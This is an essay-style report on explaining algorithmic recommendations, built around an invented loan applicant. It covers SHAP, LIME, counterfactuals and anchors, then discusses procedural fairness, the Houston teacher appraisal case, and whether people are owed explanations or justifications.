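# Explaining algorithmic recommendations: what makes a decision process fair and open to challenge

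## How a score becomes a decision, and what a fair process means

Banks use automated scores to recommend whether to grant a loan. Universities use them to rank applicants, employers to screen job candidates, and public agencies to choose whom to investigate. The output of such a system is an algorithmic recommendation. It goes to a decision-maker, the person or organisation that makes the final decision and is accountable for it. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as someone applying for a loan, a university place or a job.

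Many of these systems are too complicated for anyone to read directly, and a large research field now tries to explain their output. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's name, explainable artificial intelligence, to a 2016 call for research by the American defence agency DARPA. The European Union has since written transparency duties into its data protection and AI laws. Writers disagree about whether explaining a recommendation makes the decision process fair. Some regard explanation as the first step toward a fair process. Others hold that people are owed reasons why the decision is right, or else evidence and a review that can change the result. Sceptics doubt that explanations of scores are definite enough to ensure fairness at all.

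### One loan application

Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the steps with an invented applicant who asks a bank for a small loan. She earns €900 a month, has a stable job, and has recently defaulted twice, meaning that she failed to repay what she owed.

The bank needs a model before it can score her. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou et al., 2022) describes the usual way to build one, supervised learning. The bank collects records of past borrowers, with inputs such as income, occupation and debt history, and whether each borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm then searches a family of possible rules for the one whose predictions come closest to the recorded outcomes. It uses a "loss function", which sets how much each kind of mistake counts, and picks the rule with the smallest average loss over all past borrowers.

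People make choices at each of these points, and the choices change the scores. Kirat and colleagues reproduce an example on synthetic data in which the rule with the smallest average loss classifies 97% of a majority group correctly and 58% of a minority. If the designers instead minimise the loss for the worst-off group on the same data, the figures become 83% and 82%.

The model gives the applicant a score of 0.8, an estimate of the probability that she will default on the loan. The average across all borrowers is 0.4, which is high for a real bank but keeps the arithmetic simple. If the model is well calibrated, about eight in ten borrowers with her score will default and two in ten will repay, but the score doesn't show which group she will be in.

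A score leads to a recommendation only once someone sets a threshold, the score at which the recommendation changes. At this bank, refusal starts at 0.6. The threshold depends on how many bad loans the bank will accept and how many good customers it will turn away to avoid them, and the bank can't work that out from the score. If the bank raised the threshold to 0.85, the same woman with the same score would get a recommendation to approve. A full explanation of why the bank refused her therefore has to cover the threshold as well as the score.

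The recommendation then goes to a loan officer, who signs the refusal. *Social Responsibility of Algorithms* (Tsoukiàs, 2020) defines a decision as an irreversible allocation of resources to tasks or actions, though statutes and courts have their own definitions. By Tsoukiàs's definition, there is no decision until the officer signs. In his view, credit scoring, college admissions and the screening of job candidates mostly produce recommendations, which a person then acts on. So "the algorithm decided" is usually inexact. The phrase treats the model's estimate, the bank's threshold and the officer's signature as one thing, and it leaves out the managers who introduced the system. Tsoukiàs stresses that somebody chose to automate, for reasons, and that somebody is liable for the consequences.

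The officer's freedom is easy to overstate, though. Tsoukiàs also observes that people rarely contest automatic recommendations and that human decision-makers usually follow them, which is why so many people call them decisions. An officer who signs every refusal without reading it contributes very little. Calling the recommendation a decision is still wrong, because the officer is responsible for the refusal, but the recommendation may have largely determined the outcome.

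### Four ways to explain her score

From here on, an explanation means an account of how a system or organisation actually arrived at a recommendation or decision. It can be local, covering a single result such as this applicant's score of 0.8, or global, covering the behaviour of the whole model. Tajouri and colleagues give an example of a global explanation that ranks inputs by the average size of their effect across all borrowers, with recent defaults first, then income, then employment. Such a ranking helps an auditor, but it may be a poor guide to one person's case, because income may well matter most for a borrower with a clean record.

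If the model were a short weighted sum, the bank could show the applicant the weights. The methods that follow are for models that nobody can read this way, and they can all work just by feeding in inputs and recording the outputs.

A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a widely used one, SHAP, which starts from the average prediction and accounts for the distance between that average and the individual's score. For the applicant it gives:

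0.4 (average) + 0.2 (low income) + 0.3 (two recent defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

The shares can be worked out by imagining that a clerk opens her file one item at a time. Before he opens anything, the best available prediction is the average, 0.4. Each item then moves the prediction by an amount that can depend on which items are already open. For example, low income might add 0.1 if the clerk sees it before the defaults and 0.3 if he sees it after them, because in this model a low income makes a bad record worse. The defaults would then add 0.4 when they come after income and 0.2 when they come before it. SHAP averages each item's effect over all six possible orders. Income comes before the defaults in half of them, so income gets a share of 0.2 and the defaults get 0.3.

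Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions of this additive form, only this averaging meets three conditions. The shares must sum to the score, a missing input must get no share, and an input's share must not fall if a change to the model leaves its contribution as large as before or larger, whatever the other inputs are. The proof assumes a rule for what the model predicts when some inputs are still unseen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem leaves the choice of rule open and that the choice has consequences. The clerk might replace an unseen income with incomes drawn from all borrowers, or only from borrowers with a similar job and record. If income and employment are correlated, the two methods will give different shares.

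The 0.2 added by low income measures the applicant's income against the whole population of borrowers. It doesn't correspond to any particular pay rise, so she can't infer that a decent income would bring her score down to 0.6. Suppose two banks use models that add up a separate contribution from each input. At Bank A, an income below €1,000 adds 0.25 and any higher income adds nothing. A fifth of borrowers earn less than €1,000, so the average contribution is 0.05 and her attribution is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2. At Bank B, an income below €3,000 adds 0.4 and any higher income adds nothing. Half of borrowers earn less than €3,000, so the average is 0.2 and her attribution is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The two banks could therefore send her identical attributions. But if she earned €1,200, Bank A's model would return 0.55 and the recommendation would change to approval, while Bank B's model would still return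 0.8.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on SHAP and other methods whose shares add up in the same way. Without further assumptions, someone who has only the attribution cannot count on doing better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. A positive share does not imply that more of the input means a higher score, and a share of zero does not imply that the input is irrelevant. The result applies to any moderately rich class of models, including ordinary neural networks, but not to linear models. For the models it covers, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, as often as the question requires. The bank can do this easily, but the applicant needs the bank to do it for her or give her access.

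*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, a method that also runs the model repeatedly. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, gets the model's score for each, and gives the most weight to the copies closest to her real file. It then fits a weighted sum of a few factors to the results. With 5,000 copies and a model made of 1,000 decision trees, this took less than three seconds on a laptop. The applicant might learn how much, for cases similar to hers, each further default raises the score and each extra €100 of income lowers it.

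This simple formula approximates a complicated one over a small region, and the approximation can be poor. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches how the system actually produced its output. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful weighted sum where a model is highly non-linear even close to the individual. At Bank A, for example, an extra €50 a month changes nothing and an extra €100 takes 0.25 off the score at once, but LIME would turn that step into a gentle slope. The software can at least measure how well its formula fits the altered copies, and a bank could report that figure along with the explanation.

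A counterfactual explanation states a small change in the inputs that would have changed the recommendation, rather than giving each input a share. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells him that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant to Banks A and B would hear that she needed an income of €1,000 at Bank A and €3,000 at Bank B. These explanations show the difference that the attributions concealed, because each bank has tested the changed inputs on its model.

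There is usually more than one such statement. For example, she might also have got the loan on her present income if she had fewer defaults on her record. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change that works, but concede that it may not be the most helpful, because some facts about a person are hard to alter and some changes are unlikely ever to happen. They suggest that several different counterfactuals may be more informative, though someone at the bank still has to choose them. Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time.

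*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), published two years after LIME, introduced if-then rules called anchors. An anchor for the applicant might be "if monthly income is below €1,000 and there is more than one recent default, refuse". A rule counts as an anchor when the recommendation stays the same for nearly all files that satisfy it, however their other entries vary. Ribeiro and colleagues call the proportion of files for which it stays the same the rule's precision, and require at least 95%. Their algorithm adds one condition at a time until the rule is precise enough. Among rules that are precise enough, it favours those that apply to more cases. On data from the Lending Club website, they found that a FICO credit score of 649 or less was enough by itself for a model to predict a bad loan.

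An anchor gives conditions sufficient for refusal, but it does not tell the applicant how to get approval. If she earned €1,000, the rule would no longer apply to her, but Bank B would still refuse her. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) identifies two further gaps. First, anchors normally explain the label (approve or refuse), not the score behind it, so a person at 0.61 and a person at 0.99 can receive the same rule. Second, unless we assume that the model is fairly simple, a rule with less than perfect precision does not establish what the model will do in any particular case, because the exceptions could fall anywhere.

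### Fair outcomes and fair processes

Outcome fairness concerns how benefits, burdens and errors are distributed among people or groups. A complaint that a bank turns away reliable borrowers from a minority more often than those from the majority is about outcomes. Process fairness concerns how the bank reached its decisions.

Either the process or the outcome can be fair without the other. Suppose that one of the applicant's defaults belongs to a stranger with the same name, and that she would score above 0.6 even without it. She gets the same result as she would with a correct file, but she still has good reason to object to how the bank reached it. A bank may also check every file and hear every applicant, yet still refuse people from one district twice as often as people from the next.

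Much of what researchers know about fair processes comes from psychology, where the subject is called procedural justice. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, trace it to the discovery that people may judge the same outcome fair or unfair depending on the process behind it, and may accept a bad result if they think the process was fair. In 1975 the psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, writing about parties to legal disputes, explained such judgments by how much control people have. Process control, often called voice, is the chance to present evidence and arguments to the person who decides. Outcome control is influence over the result, which Lee and colleagues take to include the right to appeal. The applicant would have voice if she could tell the loan officer, before he signs, that both defaults date from a short illness. An online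 form with fixed fields gives her no place to explain this.

In 1980, Gerald Leventhal proposed rules that a procedure for allocating resources should follow. The survey *Organizational Justice* lists consistency, bias suppression, accuracy, correctability and ethicality among them. Consistency is easy for a fixed scoring model, which returns the same score for the same inputs whoever the applicant is. Accuracy is harder because the score depends on the accuracy of the applicant's file, and the person best placed to spot a mistake in the file may never see it. Correctability requires a way to reverse wrong decisions, which the bank has to provide because the model can't. Leventhal insisted on it because, as Lee and colleagues quote him, even well-meaning and competent decision-makers "commit errors or oversights".

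In this tradition, explanation falls under informational fairness. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 empirical studies and found that some treat informational fairness as a separate dimension, alongside the fairness of distributions, procedures and personal treatment. A process is fair in this respect if people receive a truthful and adequate account of how the decision was made. This is only one of several requirements, since a bank could be entirely candid about a procedure that allows no appeal. Lee and colleagues note in a footnote that transparency promotes procedural fairness but doesn't guarantee it, because people who can see the standard may conclude that it is unfair.

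This research measures what people perceive, and a process can seem fairer than it is. A courteous and detailed letter might satisfy the applicant even if the stranger's default stays on her file. Leventhal's rules are useful here because one can also apply them as standards, for example by checking whether the file is accurate, however she feels about it.

Computer scientists sometimes use "process fairness" in a much narrower sense, to ask which inputs a model may use. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2016), in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, define a model's process fairness as the proportion of people who consider every one of its inputs fair. They asked 100 American online workers about nine inputs for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Of these workers, 95% considered it fair to use the number of prior offences and 21% considered it fair to use race, though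 support for using race doubled to 42% if it made predictions more accurate. The researchers then trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations of inputs. The most accurate model was right 68% of the time and had a process fairness of 0.12. A model that used only prior offences was right 63% of the time and had a process fairness of 0.95.

The measure addresses a real question that voice and appeal do not address. But a bank could use only inputs that everybody accepts, record a stranger's default in an applicant's file, give her no way to point out the error, and still get a perfect mark. The wider sense of a fair process, which covers voice, accuracy and correction, is the one that bears on whether people can challenge a result.

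### Explaining, justifying and contesting a refusal

Tajouri and colleagues distinguish between explaining a decision and justifying it, though everyday speech treats the two as much the same. An explanation describes what happened in the process that led to the decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is right or acceptable. There is ongoing debate about whether those reasons must appeal to an outside norm, such as a law. The bank might explain its refusal by telling the applicant, "The model put your risk of default at 0.8, mainly because of two recent defaults and a low income, and our officer followed its recommendation to refuse." It might justify the refusal by saying, "We refuse everyone at 0.6 or above because, in our experience, loans at that level of risk leave too many people with debts they cannot afford." The explanation could be accurate in every detail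 even if the bank had no good reason for its threshold.

Contestation is the applicant's challenge to a decision. She might write: "One of those defaults belongs to another woman with my name, as the enclosed letter proves, so please correct my file and decide again." A process has contestability if it lets her make such a challenge and changes the decision when the challenge succeeds. Contestation differs from recourse, in which she accepts the refusal as valid and changes her own circumstances, for instance by finding work that pays another €100 a month. If the bank accepts her letter, it has to delete the default and run the model again, rather than just take half of the 0.3 off her score. Someone with the authority to approve the loan then has to look at the new result.

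## The case that explanation is the first step toward a fair process

The applicant could write her letter only because she knew the bank had counted two defaults against her. If the refusal had arrived without grounds, she would have had nothing to dispute. People who regard explanation as the first step toward a fair process build their argument on this point:

1. A process that can cost people something important is fair only if they can check the case against them and answer it.
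2. Nobody can check or answer a case without knowing its grounds.
3. So a process that withholds the grounds is unfair, however accurate its results are.

The first premise is close to what psychologists mean by voice and correctability. Writers on automated decisions mostly argue for the second premise. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, quote the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban, who call contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor". *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) adds that people need a good explanation even to judge whether a challenge is worth raising. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* describes a case from March 2025, when the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of those it found. The department reportedly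 revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The students received neither evidence nor grounds, so if the tool had confused one of them with a namesake or misread a joke, that student could not know which mistake to point out.

People who call explanation a "first step" toward a fair process mean that it is necessary, and none of them thinks it is enough. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call explanations "necessary but not sufficient" for the goals of law and policy. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, observes that someone who knows why the state denied her benefits still needs an appeals process to overturn the denial, and that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether they should appeal. A counterexample to the argument would therefore be someone who can check and answer a decision without an explanation,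 not a bank that explains every decision but hears no appeals.

The words "however accurate" in the conclusion need their own support. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish two reasons for letting people contest decisions, which are to correct errors and to show respect for the people affected. If correcting errors were the only reason, explanation would matter less as models improved, and at some point it might not be worth providing. Someone who cares about respect can hold that applicants are owed the grounds for a decision even if the score is right. But even someone who cares only about errors has a reason to want explanations from an accurate model, because accuracy is an average. A model that is right about 99% of 100,000 borrowers is wrong about 1,000 of them, and the average doesn't help those 1,000 show that they are the exceptions.

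### The ballots and the counting rule

Kirat and colleagues trace the demand for explanation to the rule of law. Under that principle a legal decision must be predictable, come from a transparent process and state its reasons, so that the person affected can challenge it before a judge. They want decisions made with algorithms to meet the same standards as any others.

An algorithm's output can be explained at three levels. A descriptive explanation traces every step from input to output, as a program's log file does, and usually only programmers can read it. A logical explanation gives the reason for each step, showing how the output follows from the input. Engineers use this kind to prove that software meets its specification. An argumentative explanation gives the ultimate reasons for the output, which are the data and the procedure.

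Their example of the argumentative level is an election, where the result depends on both the ballots and the rule for counting them. Suppose 40 voters put Ann first, 35 put Ben first and 25 put Carla first, and all of Carla's supporters prefer Ben to Ann. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, Ann is elected. If the top two go to a run-off, Ben wins by 60 votes to 40. To check whether officials announced the right winner, a person needs to know both the ballots and the rule.

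To check the result, a loan applicant needs the entries in her file and the rule applied to them, which consists of the model and the threshold. French law already obliges public bodies to disclose both on request. A feature attribution is not enough, because it doesn't give her a rule she could apply to her file to see whether her score of 0.8 is correct.

Kirat and colleagues concede that argumentative explanations become problematic for algorithms that change with each run, and for black boxes in which nobody can trace a logical link from input to output. They also leave open whether explainability can achieve fairness at all. Their version is further limited because the rule of law constrains public powers. It plainly applies to a school district, but what it requires of a private bank is less clear.

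### The Houston teachers

The best illustration of the argument so far comes from the Houston Independent School District, which from 2011 appraised teachers partly by their students' progress on standardised tests. In some years, that progress made up half of the appraisal. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the scoring. A private company, SAS, ran software called EVAAS that compared the average growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The software divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the result, called the index, to assign one of five ratings. If a teacher's students gained 3 points less than the average and the standard error was 1.2, her index would be −2.5. Any index below −2 earned the lowest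 rating, "well below".

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014.

Texas law entitled teachers facing dismissal to have a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses, present their own evidence to a hearing examiner, and address the school board before it ruled. But they had no way to check their scores. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and disclosed them to neither the teachers nor the district. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so, and it conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score from the information available to her. The plaintiffs' expert could not reproduce the scores either, even with far more access to the code than any teacher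 had.

The court measured this against an established standard for dismissing public school teachers, which requires the employer to state the cause "in sufficient detail" for the teacher to show any error in it. The judge noted that errors could come from anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code, and found that the record "amply supports" the teachers' claim. This is close to the second premise of the first-step argument, because the teachers had every opportunity to speak but could make little use of it without being able to find out what to say.

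Kirat and colleagues read the case as enshrining a constitutional right to explainability. That is too strong, since the judge was deciding whether the claim could go forward, and granted other parts of the district's motion. The case did not go to trial. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district settled that October, paying $237,000 in legal fees and agreeing to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the union, the AFT, the district also agreed to set up a panel of staff and officials to advise on teacher appraisal. The settlement as reported gave teachers protection from the scores but did not include an explanation of them.

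The case also shows how much an explanation can need to include. The judge used "accuracy" to mean that the company had calculated the score correctly by its own method, with the right data for the teacher's students and for all the students it compared them with. To check that, a teacher would have needed both the data and the procedure, which are the two parts of an argumentative explanation. A list of the factors that had lowered her score would not have been enough. The judge treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question, so a teacher who saw the whole calculation could still have had reason to object to the measure.

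### From describing a rule to criticising it

Selbst and Barocas are interested in that further kind of objection. They leave government decisions aside and ask what people in the private sector gain when someone opens a model and describes its rules. One answer is that explanation respects people's dignity, and another is that it helps them get a different result next time. The most important answer here is that it lets people debate whether the rules are justified, which nobody can do without knowing what the model relies on.

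But a description of how a model works does not by itself show what is wrong with it. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually rely on intuition to get from one to the other, and that writers on the subject seldom acknowledge this. Their main example is a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues examined, which predicted complications from pneumonia. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Anyone who knows a little about the two diseases can see that something is wrong. The pattern in the records was real, but it existed because asthma patients watch their breathing, go to hospital sooner and get more intensive treatment when they arrive. A hospital that sent them home as low-risk cases would have put them in danger. The experts could find the problem without a statistical test because the model was simple enough to read.

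Another example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. LIME showed that it was relying mainly on snow in the background, which is not part of what makes an animal a wolf. The mistake could have arisen if photographers tend to find wolves in snowy places.

Similarly, the loan applicant might learn that the model had lowered her score because of the make of her phone. She wouldn't need to know any statistics to object that this is no reason to refuse a loan. This extends the first-step argument, because the explanation lets her dispute the rule as well as the facts the bank applied it to.

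Selbst and Barocas acknowledge, however, that intuition fails in harder cases. Suppose the pneumonia model had relied on a history of skin cancer. A doctor would find that strange, but would have no good grounds for calling it an error or a discovery. In a real case, a company found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in the job. Its chief analytics officer took this as a sign that they made active choices. Perhaps they did, but being easy to tell is poor evidence that a story is true. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies were in the snow, and they suspect the story would have been just as convincing the other way round.

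This is a serious limit, because people value machine learning largely for finding patterns that nobody would have guessed. Selbst and Barocas conclude that critics also need records of how developers built the model and why they made their choices. Their argument supports explanation as a starting point for criticism, but formal testing is needed to show how often explanations reveal wrong decisions.

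### The right to speak up for oneself

Vredenburgh gives a reason why private organisations as well as public ones might owe people explanations. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. A limit counts as a right if it protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes only a tolerable burden.

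Vredenburgh calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to present their interests and values to those who make the rules, plan their lives around existing rules, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. The last two abilities are connected, since it makes little sense for someone to spend years qualifying for something if an error could shut them out and they could do nothing about it. These abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, including private ones that distribute goods important to justice, among which Vredenburgh counts access to credit.

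To plan, people need to know the rules and, in general terms, what leads to the results the rules reward, such as what helps borrowers repay. To influence a rule or hold someone to account for applying it, they need what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons in its favour. In this report's terms, such an explanation is already partly a justification, so her right to explanation requires more than an account of how the bank reached 0.8.

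She tests her claim against a case in which someone managed without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal agency responsible. No employer had given an explanation, but a piece of evidence was enough to bring the complaint, and evidence is often easier to provide than an explanation.

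Vredenburgh replies by imagining people in Kyle's position whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would never have complained, because a layperson who learns one fact about a decision often can't see what is wrong with it. People need to know the reasons behind a decision before they can challenge those reasons. For instance, someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a questionable proxy.

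This is a good reply, but it supports a weaker claim than the first-step argument's second premise, that nobody can answer a case without knowing its grounds. Behm's father came close to doing so. Vredenburgh shows that a system relying on scraps of evidence will mostly serve people who have experts in the family. That is enough for her argument, since she only has to show that explanation protects the interest better than the alternatives. It is also a separate complaint about fairness, though one about unequal access to a remedy.

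The cost condition raises a different difficulty, because a simple explanation may be too crude to help anyone find a mistake, an accurate one may be too complicated to use, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh argues that a general description of the rule is often enough. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the algorithm would assign her $1,000 for every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she had no income and was entitled to help. She might then receive a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with seasonal or insecure work could recognise the mistake in their own notices without a detailed account of their individual cases.

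Some rules are more complex than dividing a sum, so Vredenburgh would also give people free access to experts and advocates. She points to Indiana, which automated welfare eligibility decisions. Applicants received notices with the words "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), however, in *No Right to an Explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

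### Explained to whom, and for what

The charge of poor targeting is easier to assess once we know who wants the explanation. Kirat and colleagues say anyone designing an explanation should ask who it is for, what need it meets, and what that person will do with it. They argue that an explanation built for one purpose generally won't suit another. But *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) finds that many policy texts call for explainability without specifying whether explanations should be global or local, or whether they should come before or after a decision.

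An applicant refused by a bank has to decide whether to challenge the refusal, accept it, or change something and apply again. To choose, she needs to be told in ordinary language which entries in her file the model used, which of them led to the refusal, and where the threshold lies, because she could not use a log of every calculation.

The loan officer, by contrast, must decide whether to follow the recommendation, so it helps him to know what the model leaves out and for which kinds of borrower it tends to be wrong. If he knows that it treats every default alike, he has a reason to ask the applicant what caused her two defaults, and to give weight to her answer that both came from one short illness. Telling him that she would have passed with an income of €1,000 does not give him that reason.

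An auditor wants to know whether the bank treats people properly in general. She needs the model, the data and thousands of past decisions so she can compare error rates between groups or test what happens when one input changes. She may discover that the bank treats one district worse than another, which no explanation of a single refusal would reveal.

A bank can therefore truthfully call its model explainable because its auditors can question it, even if its customers learn nothing. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025), in *Am I Being Treated Fairly?*, list eleven methods that use counterfactual explanations to check fairness. By their classification, only two help ordinary users or non-experts, and most serve developers. Pamuk raises a related worry about transparency rules. She thinks they give far more power to AI experts from private companies than to citizens or officials,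 because the experts are the ones who can understand the disclosed information. Vredenburgh's free advocates would address that worry only if they worked for the people who came to them.

The case for individual explanations depends partly on whether applicants can leave the checking to an auditor. Suárez Ferreira and colleagues consider a comparison with medicine, where patients take prescribed drugs without verifying their safety because the drugs have met set standards and a qualified prescriber is accountable. They reply that automated decisions still lack established oversight of that kind. The case would weaken if oversight improved, but it would not disappear. An auditor who samples a thousand files will probably miss the one that wrongly includes a stranger's default, an error the applicant would recognise immediately.

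### A wrong entry in the file

That stranger's default is also the best counterexample to the second premise. Suppose the bank shows the applicant her file but tells her nothing about the model, not even that it uses one. She could still write her letter about the default that isn't hers, and perhaps succeed.

Selbst and Barocas observe in a footnote that Wachter and colleagues give only one example of how a counterfactual could help someone contest a decision, and that it depends on inaccurate or missing data rather than on what the model inferred from the data. Selbst and Barocas regard this situation as rare.

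A defender of the first-step argument can answer that the applicant must know the bank used the entry and that it mattered. The bank may hold hundreds of facts about her and use only twenty to calculate her score. If the model doesn't use the default, correcting it changes nothing, and she hasn't challenged the real reason for the refusal. If the correction only lowers her score from 0.8 to 0.65, she is still above the 0.6 threshold for refusal, and she would have done better to tell the officer about her illness as well.

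The answer is partly right. An explanation would help her choose the best challenge and avoid a futile one. But she can make this challenge without an explanation, because she can insist on a correction and leave the bank to find out whether the result changes. She does need some account of the second decision. Otherwise the bank could send the same letter again, and she couldn't tell whether it had ignored her proof.

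The counterexample also works only because one person can recognise the error. A Houston teacher might have noticed a wrong test score for one of her own students, but her rating also depended on the scores of students across the state whom she had never met. The district admitted that mistakes could occur, and the court found that even a known mistake would not be corrected promptly. An error in the code would have been even harder for teachers to detect, because no file would have shown it.

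Some challenges to a rule can also begin without an explanation. Under American employment guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a hiring rate for one group that is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 40% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio is 50%, and a rejected woman can point to those figures without knowing how the employer chose. Vredenburgh cites this area of law with approval because an employer with a troubling hiring pattern must then justify its practice.

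The second premise is therefore too strong if "grounds" means an account of the model. It is much more plausible if "grounds" means whatever a person needs to make her particular objection. The applicant needs her file to dispute a fact. Like the teachers, she needs the data and the procedure to dispute a calculation. To dispute the threshold of 0.6, she needs to know that it exists and why the bank chose it.

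## The case that people are owed a justification

Suppose the bank gives the applicant her file, the model and the threshold so that she can check its work. Both defaults are hers, and both date from a short illness. She runs the model herself and gets 0.8, so she knows the bank followed its own procedure. She still doesn't know whether two defaults of that kind are a good reason to refuse her a small loan, or whether 0.6 is a sensible threshold. Several philosophers and computer scientists conclude that, to be fair, the bank owes her reasons that show the refusal is right by some standard, and that no account of the calculation can supply those reasons.

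*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates four things an organisation might tell people: which inputs and procedures influenced the outcome, why its standards are just, how someone can correct the outcome or have it reviewed, and who approved the decision and supervises it. Providing one does not provide the others. SHAP's shares, for instance, describe only how much each input influenced the outcome.

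### A norm from outside the system

Clément Henin, then a doctoral student at the research institute Inria, and his supervisor Daniel Le Métayer made this case in *Beyond Explainability* (2021). According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), they hold that explainability is not enough to make an algorithmic system legitimate, and that the key requirements are justifiability and contestability. Tajouri and colleagues report that Henin and Le Métayer treat an explanation as a transfer of knowledge from the system to a person, which is descriptive and refers only to the system itself. To justify an outcome is to judge whether it is good, which requires a standard outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm.

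*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between explaining and justifying a decision with a bank that refuses a loan and says it took the applicant's age into account. This may help the applicant understand the refusal, but it isn't a valid justification under anti-discrimination law. The bank would have to show how the refusal follows from its policy, for instance that borrowers must be of legal age and finish repaying before they retire. A man of 58 who wants a ten-year loan and plans to retire at 65 can then see how the policy applies to him. He can also argue that the policy is bad, which he couldn't do when he knew only that his age had counted.

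Henin and Le Métayer built a tool, Algocate, that lets people question a decision system and get tailored answers. Tajouri and colleagues sketch how a loan applicant might challenge a decision this way. A bank refuses her a loan because her debt-to-income ratio exceeds the 45% limit in its credit policy, which is based on national consumer credit rules. She objects that her new permanent job raises her income. The bank replies that the limit is meant to prevent excessive debt and that the bank must hold all applicants to the same standard.

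The applicant now has a fact, a norm and the norm's purpose, and she can dispute any of them. Suppose her debts cost her €900 a month and her old income was €1,800, a ratio of 50%. If the new job pays €2,250, the ratio is 40% and the bank's own rule no longer supports the refusal. The bank's last reply is weak, because the bank could still treat everyone alike if it used everyone's current income. She could work this out only because the bank had committed itself to a rule and a reason for it.

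Software can handle such a challenge only if someone has already written the norms that cover the case in a form it can process. This is the main objection to tools like Algocate. *Contestable Black Boxes*, which proposes checking decisions against formal norms, acknowledges a similar limit and says its approach should work best where regulation is very clear and depends little on outside facts. Dignum and colleagues add that automated arbitration would require the institution to set a strict list of the kinds of argument and evidence it allows, though they think people should be able to contest the list too.

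*A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes rule-based software for legal questions. If none of its rules apply, the software reports that the situation is outside the scope of the regulations. If some rules apply but the case satisfies none of them, it returns "undecided" and asks the user for missing information. If the case satisfies one rule that requires an action and another that prohibits it, it returns "Contradictory". The software is open about these limits, but it leaves the hardest cases to a person. The loan applicant's case may well be one of them, since few credit policies will have a clause about defaults during an illness.

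The objection is a stronger reason against automating justifications than against owing people one. A loan officer can decide what the policy is for, and whether it should cover the applicant's illness, without first translating the policy into logic. But he is slower than an automated system, and a bank that refuses thousands of applications a week will want to keep the speed.

### Right for reasons the model never used

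Henin and Le Métayer hold that explanations are not enough. The ethicists Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that people who have justifications don't need explanations at all. They define transparency as an algorithm's inner workings being open to scrutiny, at least through a partial view such as LIME's. They examine four reasons people want it: to secure fair procedures, to plan, to challenge decisions, and to know whom to trust. They argue that justifiability serves each of these aims at least as well.

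On their account, a decision is correct when it meets the standards appropriate to its context, and its correct-making features are the ones that make it meet those standards. For a medical treatment, these might be that the expected outcome suits the patient's priorities and that the evidence supports the forecast of that outcome. Someone understands why the treatment is right if her belief that it is right rests on a grasp of such features.

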